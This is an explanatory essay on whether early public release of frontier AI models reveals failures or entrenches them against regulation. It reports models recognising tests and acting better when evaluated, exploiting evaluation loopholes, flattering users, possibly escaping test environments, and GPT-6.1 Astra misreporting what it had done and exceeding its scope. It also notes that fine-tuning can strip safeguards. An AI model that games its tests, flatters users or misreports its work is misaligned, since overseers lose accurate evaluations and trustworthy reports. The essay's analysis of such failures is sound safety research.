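# Does early public release of frontier AI make it safer, or make it harder to regulate?

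## What is early public release, and what is the dispute about?

Early public release means making an AI model available to the public while important failures and effects are still unknown. The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Companies that release these models argue that ordinary use reveals failures that testing misses, and that each release therefore helps make the next model safer. Critics answer that ordinary use also creates a public that would lose something if the product were withdrawn, which makes officials hesitate to restrict it.

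### From training to release

A language model takes in a string of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again so that the model answers requests well and avoids certain harmful answers.

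According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers usually then alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. They build the finished model into a larger system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A company can therefore change the model inside a product without renaming the product. ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, among others, with smaller updates to the weights in between. In this dispute, "release" covers all of these changes as well as the original launch.

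Before outsiders receive a model, the developer runs pre-release evaluations. These include sets of questions with known answers, measurements of dangerous skills such as hacking, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can stop a launch: in 2026 OpenAI gave up the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it strayed outside its assigned scope too often in testing, as the Albanian-language site Mesazhi reported in *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*

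Performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Part of this gap is harmless for safety, since models often do worse in practice than on benchmarks. But the report also finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software surrounds it, and that methods for anticipating misuse under those conditions remain immature. It also reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

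### Forms of access, and which ones a developer can reverse

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The dispute over early release is mainly about the five arrangements below, which overlap somewhat with those levels.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
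|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer, for its own work | All access, with no loss to outside users |
| Limited release | Selected organisations or testers | All access, at a cost to a short list of known users |
| Staged release | A group that widens in steps, or one that gains features in steps | Access at any step, at a cost that grows as the group grows |
| General public access | Anyone who meets the provider's terms | Access or a particular version, at a cost to everyone who has come to rely on it |
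| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No copy that somebody has already downloaded |

Internal deployment is the easiest of these to stop but the hardest for outsiders to see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies it as an area about which the public and policymakers know especially little. Limited release gives a small number of outsiders access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends starting this way because a developer with a few chosen customers can update or shut down every instance of the system with little disruption. A staged release then extends access to more people. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, gives the example of outside auditors and expert red-teamers who receive a model before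 the general public does.

All these forms are reversible because the developer hosts the model. The model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests to it. The researcher Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for arrangements of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as letting the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. A developer that discovers a bad update can also withdraw it and restore the earlier version for everybody at once (a rollback).

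A developer loses that control when it releases a model's weights for download. The weights are a file, and anyone who has copied it can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Their account has some authority because they come from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. After publication, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, and any correction it issues reaches only those who choose to install it. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can also undo the safeguards from post-training, and whoever does this can pass the altered model on to people who lack the skill to do it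 themselves.

Early release does not require a developer to publish weights on the first day. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners examined the model first, wider hosted access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Every step before the release of the weights was reversible. They also defend open weights themselves, arguing that outside researchers can inspect the model directly and defenders can run it on their own infrastructure.

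Hosted access is only partly reversible. A developer can withdraw a model, but not what other people have already made with it. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this can spread advanced capabilities even when the stronger model is closed. Wide use may also make people less willing to switch a hosted model off. The technical step is much the same for a hundred users as for a billion, but shutting off a billion has far greater consequences for the users and for the officials who might order it.

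### The growth of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced one million users five days later. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI's own counts of weekly users were 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In late September 2026 OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Weekly users therefore doubled in eight months during 2025 but grew by only half over roughly the following year.

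Apart from the UBS estimate, these figures are a company's statements about its own success, and headline totals do not always count the same thing. CTV News reported that the one billion active users OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 included users of all its products, among them the programming tool Codex.

User counts don't measure how heavily people use a product. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025 about 700 million ChatGPT users, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. That average doesn't distinguish someone who asks for one recipe from someone who works with ChatGPT all day, a difference that matters a good deal for the argument about regulation.

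### The knowledge claim and the political claim

The knowledge claim is that public use of a model reveals failures that other methods miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses this claim to justify iterative deployment, the company's policy of releasing a series of increasingly capable models and using what it learns from each to make the next safer. The document concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

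Nobody doubts that users of a released model run into problems. It is harder to show that internal use, longer testing or a limited release would have missed those problems. Even then, release makes AI safer only if the developer notices the failures, corrects them and carries the corrections into later models, and if the harm done in the meantime is smaller than the harm prevented by what the developer learns.

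The political claim is that public use makes people dependent on a product, which makes later rules harder to pass or enforce. People are dependent in this sense if losing the product would seriously disrupt their work or hurt them emotionally. According to the claim, once people build the product into their jobs or private lives, they object to restrictions, or officials expect them to. Officials then drop, weaken or delay the rule, or exempt products already on the market, which is known as grandfathering.

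That sequence can fail at several points. People may use a chatbot every day but switch easily to a competitor's, or depend on one heavily but never write to a legislator. Mass use might also make regulation easier, because a product with a billion users will have some who are injured, and newspapers and the injured users' families can press for rules.

The knowledge claim and the political claim are compatible. A very large and varied body of users could both reveal more about a model and make it harder for governments to regulate afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. If both claims hold, early release makes the dilemma worse, because wide use produces both the evidence and the resistance to acting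 on it.

How much harm a weaker regulator does depends on the fault. If a developer wants to fix a fault and knows how, a weaker regulator may do the public little harm. But some faults are expensive to fix, and some may be part of why people keep using the product. An outside rule could be the only remedy for these, and knowing more about them would do little to make up for being unable to impose one.

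### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the knowledge claim would be a documented failure that the developer tested for and missed, that the public then found, and that led to a change in that model or a later one. This evidence would be stronger if the failure depended on something testers could hardly reproduce, such as months of continuous use by the same person. Failures that testers had warned about before the company released the model anyway would count against the claim, as would failures that a trial with a few thousand people would have caught. Harms that went unrecognised for a long time among millions of users would also count against it, because they would show that wide use does not by itself produce knowledge.

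User numbers alone are very weak evidence for the political claim because they measure only reach. Estimates of what people would lose without the product are better evidence. In a study cited by Chatterji and colleagues, Collis and Brynjolfsson used choice experiments to estimate that generative AI produced at least $97 billion in consumer surplus in the United States in 2024. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A sum that large makes it plausible that a broad ban would meet resistance. It does not show that a narrower rule would, such as one that required a warning or removed a single feature, or that any official has ever backed down.

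Better evidence would come from how officials behave. The claim would gain support if legislators or regulators cited the losses of existing users when softening a rule, reversed a restriction after users complained, or treated a popular product more gently than an equally risky one that few people use. Evidence against it would include regulators restricting a very popular product and holding their position. A bill that fails because of industry lobbying or rivalry with another country supports the claim only if users' dependence helped defeat it, and in practice these causes will often be hard to separate.

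### The separate question of intent

The charge that companies release models early *in order to* become too popular to regulate is stronger than the political claim and needs evidence of intent. A useful product creates dependence whatever its maker intends, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want as many users as possible as soon as possible. In early 2026, OpenAI presented its 900 million weekly users as a sign that frontier AI was "becoming part of everyday life". The statement shows that the company welcomed wide use, as almost any consumer business would, but it doesn't express a political plan.

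Evidence for the charge might include an internal document that sets a release date with future legislation in mind, or testimony from people who took part in the decision. User mobilization, a company's effort to get its users to press officials on its behalf, would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the company may have built its following for revenue and only later used it politically. The political claim can be true even if the charge is false. If officials do hesitate to restrict products that many people depend on, they will hesitate just as much when the company never planned for that effect.

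## Why do developers say that public release makes AI safer?

OpenAI has set out the argument for iterative deployment more fully than any other developer. The argument rests on five premises: laboratories cannot foresee everything people will do with a model; capability grows gradually; failures do little harm while models are weak; lessons from weak models still apply to stronger ones; and the public and its lawmakers need experience of the technology to adapt to it. The premise about lawmakers implies that release helps regulation, contrary to the political claim that early release makes AI harder to regulate.

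### The limits of the laboratory

OpenAI (2024) repeated its 2023 statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on downloadable models. The company had applied this view to GPT-3 in 2020. Because it could not predict how people would use the model, it did not release the weights and instead sold access through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a hosted model. This let OpenAI widen access over time and respond to misuse. OpenAI also said it chose an API because sales would help pay for its research.

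The comment's main example is hackers working for governments, who used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI and Microsoft detected several such groups and disrupted their operations, which was possible only because OpenAI hosted the models. This is good evidence for hosting a model, but weaker evidence for opening it to the public. OpenAI had worried about phishing emails as early as 2019, so it already knew that attackers might use its models. It learned who the attackers were and how they worked while they were getting help from the model.

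### Gradual progress and cheap mistakes

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations and let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans.

In its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were right, developers could learn little about AGI from today's models and could only practise for its arrival. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which would make the current model the best available guide to the next one.

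In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as plausible past jumps. He worries most about a future jump where existing safety methods stop working just as failures become far more dangerous.

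Even if average progress is smooth, a model's hacking skill could rise by similar amounts for years until one ordinary step took it past most companies' defences. In 2023, discussing AI that speeds up its own development, OpenAI wrote of the transition that "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". The assumption that progress will be gradual is therefore least likely to hold then, when a mistake would do the most harm.

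The premise that failures do little harm leaves open who is harmed. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared OpenAI to a drug company that sells a medicine with known safety problems and promises to learn from the patients. Drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have consented, and Mizrahi is right that nobody asked the public for consent. But he also notes that drug companies keep studying a medicine after approval, to find its effects on a larger population and over a longer time. So he and OpenAI agree that companies can learn from wide use, but disagree about how much a company should have to prove beforehand. That is harder to settle for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use to test.

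OpenAI accepted from the start that failures would become more harmful. In 2023 it said that it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of release, such as helping malicious actors or "accelerating an unsafe race," came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it said that it might instead restrict a model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or release things the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

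### Do the lessons carry over?

User feedback has clearly improved later models in some respects. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. He said its advantage came from releasing its models publicly, which let people spend two years marking their answers as good or bad. OpenAI used those judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people approve of.

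But developers can use feedback from users to make a product more attractive without making it safer. Noam Shazeer, the founder of the chatbot company Character.AI, told the same newspaper that engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time he applied user feedback. Using feedback this way can also make a product worse, as it did in 2025 when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

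Applying these lessons to much stronger models is even harder. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It does not claim that a long record of safe chatbots shows how a system able to do its own AI research would behave. Lessons about the developer's own operations, such as how to monitor accounts or respond to an incident, are probably the most likely to last because they depend less on how a particular model works.

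### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for phishing or to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It released only a small version at first and gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration. Critics called the fears exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to assess the models and evaluate the effects of each stage. After seeing no significant misuse, it published the full weights some months after the first announcement.

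In the 2025 document, OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of a view of progress it had since abandoned. The company wrote that it had treated the model with "outsized caution", as one would if AGI were going to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, publicly accused the company of rewriting its history. Nolan quotes him as writing that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. None of this, he said, depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He also objected to the burden of proof he saw in the new account, which was to "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

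OpenAI's own earlier account supports Brundage's version of the history. In its comment to the NTIA, the company described GPT-2 as an experiment in staged release and praised iterative deployment "across both product releases and weight releases". A year later, it cited the GPT-2 release as an example of the opposite approach. The 2025 passage also seems to have been reworded. Zvi quotes it as saying that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, whereas the company's page now reads "initially didn't release". The newer wording is more accurate, but it keeps the motive that Brundage disputes. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

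Nobody knew in advance what people would do with GPT-2, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out, so the absence of misuse does not show that the caution was a mistake. The dispute still matters for later models because it affects what iterative deployment means in practice. It includes holding a model back and widening access only as evidence comes in if the GPT-2 release was an early case of it, but is closer to releasing by default if that release was an overreaction.

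### An argument for slowing down?

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepted most of OpenAI's premises but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a company that truly wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these.

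Alexander also argued that releasing a chatbot that is harmless in itself can be dangerous if it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but if the new date was right, researchers had eight years to learn how to control such systems instead of the expected twenty.

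OpenAI's reply, as Alexander understood it, was that having the models to work with speeds up both safety research and society's adjustment. He thought that this did not justify going at full speed, so he guessed at three fuller arguments the company might have in mind:

- **The race argument.** Suppose that careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can use up that lead only once, and a pause is worth more later, when there are dangerous models to study.
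- **The compute argument.** Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in algorithms. Later progress then depends on enormous computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide, so AI is less likely to leap from slightly smarter than people to vastly smarter.
- **The fire alarm argument.** At some point an AI will do something frightening on a small scale, and governments and companies will respond. It would be better for that to happen five years before the real danger than five months before it.

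Alexander doubted all three arguments. He wrote that OpenAI's leads had not lasted, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months. The safety researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems. He also thought each argument relied on companies and governments behaving well later, when more money would be at stake.

The race and compute arguments have another weakness as defences of iterative deployment. They are reasons to do research quickly, which a company could do without releasing anything. Only the fire alarm argument depends on outsiders seeing what AI can do, and it leads to the best reply to Alexander. If OpenAI would train new models at the same speed whether or not it released them, withholding them would give society no extra time and would only widen the gap between what the company had built and what voters and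 legislators knew about. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, the large technology companies did something like this before ChatGPT, announcing new models or offering demonstrations but keeping the full products to themselves.

This reply works only if release does not affect the speed of development. Zvi argues that ChatGPT's main effects were on that speed, because it acted as a "starting gun" for spending on language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company.

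### What ChatGPT's launch did to rivals' safety reviews

The evidence that ChatGPT changed how rivals behaved is fairly strong. In January 2023, two months after the launch, the Philadelphia Inquirer interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta. One said that Meta employees had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Google had declared a "code red". An internal Google presentation described a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company accepted when releasing AI, according to a New York Times report quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*. ChatGPT probably pushed Google to launch its chatbot Bard that March, according to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

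*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the release of ChatGPT as an unintended signal from OpenAI. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a modest research preview, built on a model that its business customers already used. Rivals saw the public's enthusiasm and sped up or bypassed their own reviews. The paper contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper credits Anthropic with avoiding "frantic corner-cutting". Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the paper led to a confrontation between her and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

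It is less certain how much the shorter reviews reduced safety, because the companies were partly reviewing risks to their own reputations. Google employees complained that the company kept products back for fear of bad publicity, and public relations staff reviewed some of Meta's projects. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, said that the people warning of harms had never had much power there. In her view, Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Both companies told the newspaper that they still put responsible release first. Competition can also encourage work on safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, meaning methods for making a model behave as its developer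 intends.

Even so, the episode counts against the doctrine on its own terms. Much of what large companies had learned from earlier releases was to release less. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, after users had prompted it into racist statements, and Meta took down its science tool Galactica after three days in November 2022. ChatGPT's success made it commercially harder for these companies to keep holding back. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published the month after these reports, treated an unsafe race as something that might one day change the company's plans.

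### The prediction about regulation

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to understand AI and "to put regulation in place". The opposing political claim is that wide use makes AI harder to regulate. Both predictions can be compared with what governments did.

Release did get politicians' attention. Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, had issued statements about AI and supported an international partnership on it well before ChatGPT, but AI was not a central subject at their summits in 2021 and 2022. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the release of ChatGPT then spurred important developments in AI governance. A product that politicians and voters could try for themselves had moved AI further up the agenda than years of expert principles, which fits the argument that withholding models leaves lawmakers uninformed.

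Attention isn't the same as regulation, though, and a summit declaration requires very little of AI companies. Better evidence for OpenAI's prediction would be a binding rule that addressed a failure found through public use and applied to products people already relied on. The rule would also have to come in time, because a rule based on experience with one model does little good if a much more powerful model is already in general use. If legislators learned about AI from a popular product and then exempted that product, OpenAI would be right that release informs lawmakers, but its critics would be right that release makes AI harder to regulate.

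Some critics see the doctrine as a way to avoid rules. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was part of a broader effort "to minimize real government oversight". Nolan's article includes no evidence from Chaudhry to support this claim about intent.

### What OpenAI says after the pauses of 2026

OpenAI still defends wide access, but it now gives more weight to a different reason. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe learning from how people used OpenAI's systems as part of the company's second phase. They say a third phase is now beginning, which aims to make advanced AI abundant and affordable, and eventually to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They argue that the future is safer if many people hold power than if a few companies or governments do. This argument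 is about who controls AI, so it doesn't depend on public use revealing more faults.

They also concede something to Alexander, writing that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety work and society can keep pace. But they leave that decision to future coordination among governments and companies, and meanwhile list an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals.

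Two months later, in August 2026, OpenAI did slow down by itself, announcing that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It explained that developing and testing models internally also becomes riskier as they become more capable. Altman presented the pause as consistent with the company's past promises, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The 2023 text does make such a promise, but it concerned deployment, and the new danger arose before deployment. This also complicates the case for withholding models, because a model that can escape its test environment is dangerous even if it is never released.

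OpenAI's promises about its most dangerous models have become less strict. Its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates models from Low to Critical. In 2024, OpenAI told the NTIA that it would not deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and that it would "not even train" Critical ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI revised the framework between the two statements, so "Critical" may not mean exactly the same thing in both.

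Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and adds that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Whatever OpenAI had learned from earlier releases had not automatically made the newer model more trustworthy.

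In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage: isolated computing environments during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment; and protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. Zvi had argued in 2025 that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI did stop in 2026, but the warnings that prompted it came mainly from its own training runs and internal tests, before the public had used the models.

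## What can millions of users find that testers cannot?

The problems that made OpenAI stop in 2026 were common enough to appear in its own tests. Public use has its clearest advantage in finding much rarer failures. A simple probability calculation shows how large that advantage is and how much it depends on whether anybody notices a failure when it happens.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

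Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a failure in one conversation doesn't affect the chance of a failure in another. The chance that *n* conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this reaches 95 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, because the chance of seeing no failure has to fall to 1 in 20. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply this rule to OpenAI's models and calculate that a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003 percent of replies.

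Even if testing finds no failures, there could therefore be many after release. If 100,000 test conversations contain no failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, a rate just under that limit would produce nearly 36,000 failures a week.

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million test conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The table compares a test, one week of a rollout to 1 percent of users, and one week of full release. The figures are illustrative and assume one conversation per user per week, the same independent one-in-a-million chance of failure in every conversation, testers who check every reply, and users who report 1 percent of the failures they encounter.

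| | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Rollout to 1% of users | 12 million | 12 | over 99.9% | 0.12 | about 11% |
| Full release | 1.2 billion | 1,200 | over 99.9% | 12 | over 99.9% |

The test is very likely to miss the failure, and full release is almost certain to reveal it within a week. This is the statistical basis for the claim that release reveals failures testing misses, and researchers who study rare behaviour accept it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in general use.

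But the small rollout does hardly better than the test, despite having 120 times as many conversations. The failure almost certainly occurs, but probably none of the twelve people who encounter it will report it to the developer. Checking every reply in a small test can therefore be as useful as running a far larger trial in which almost no replies are checked.

The developer also learns no more from each failure in a full release, because under these assumptions it gets one report for every hundred failures, however many users it has. The first report does come sooner, after about 14 hours on average, compared with about eight weeks in the small rollout. But more people encounter the failure while the developer works out what went wrong. If that takes a week, the full release exposes another 1,200 people to it, compared with another 12 in the small rollout.

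A developer can also improve its chances by detecting a larger share of failures. If automated checks caught a quarter of the failures in the small rollout, the developer could expect three detections a week and would have a 95 percent chance of at least one. That would take no additional users, though it would mean inspecting many private conversations.

### Where the formula breaks down

Testers who try one phrasing of a request once may learn little about how a model will respond to the phrasings that users choose. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it instead chose words at random according to their probabilities, and the researchers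 collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of a hundred or more.

An average failure rate doesn't show how risk varies between users. A rate of one in a million might mean that everyone runs the same tiny risk, or that one user in a million has an unusual habit, language or illness that triggers the failure every time. In the second case, a rollout to 12 million people would include about 12 such users, and extending it for another month would mostly produce more failures among the same 12. The developer would have to reach more people to find other affected users. Testers who all work for one company might never include such a user.

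Adversaries try one approach after another until something works, then repeat it, so their attempts are not like random draws, and the failure rate rises once they succeed. Public release will attract more adversaries than any team of testers could imitate, but they have good reason to hide what they find, so the developer learns from them only if it detects what they are doing.

The formula also counts conversations, but some harm builds up over months. If a chatbot gradually draws a lonely person away from friends, a tester might not mark any single reply as a failure. Twelve million separate conversations on one day contain no information about the effect of six months of daily use. A large user base helps reveal rare harms, but adding users doesn't shorten the six months, and somebody still has to measure how those users are doing.

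Finally, the 1 percent reporting rate is at best an average over very different failures. People readily complain about a broken feature, but someone who receives a confident, false answer may never discover the error, and someone who likes being flattered has no reason to complain. The reporting rate for failures like these could be close to zero, so even 1,200 a week might produce no warning.

### Models that recognise tests

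A test can also fail because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The model correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

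That experiment measures whether a model *can* tell the difference when asked, not whether it notices during the test or acts on what it notices. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit remarks about being under evaluation for alignment. They found them in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018 percent of samples from real use. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it found such awareness in 14 percent of GPT-5's samples and could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

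If a model misbehaves less often when it recognises a test, a million extra test prompts only give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves in tests. Public use shows how often it misbehaves in real use. But a developer could get much the same benefit from a test that the model can't distinguish from real use.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a request the model refuses today might still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, or one in a billion. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability, and they estimate it by computing the probability of a particular harmful answer directly or by sampling many answers.

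The method then works in three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of a few hundred requests, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), that rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. In the extreme tail, the points tend to fall near a straight line.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 90,000 requests, and convert that score back into a probability.

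The researchers tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but it can be enough to distinguish a failure that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

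The "deployments" in these experiments were larger samples from the same source as the test sample, up to about a thousand times its size. The forecasts assume that the public will send the same mixture of requests as the testers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that users may find new uses for a capable model, but they did not test how accurate the forecasts would be in either case.

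Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed to estimate how likely a request is to produce a harmful one. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from this unsafe version, and then weight them to correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

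Importance sampling has a drawback for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the technique deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. A laboratory can keep harmful text in its files, but an agent can do real damage during a test, for example by breaking into another company's servers.

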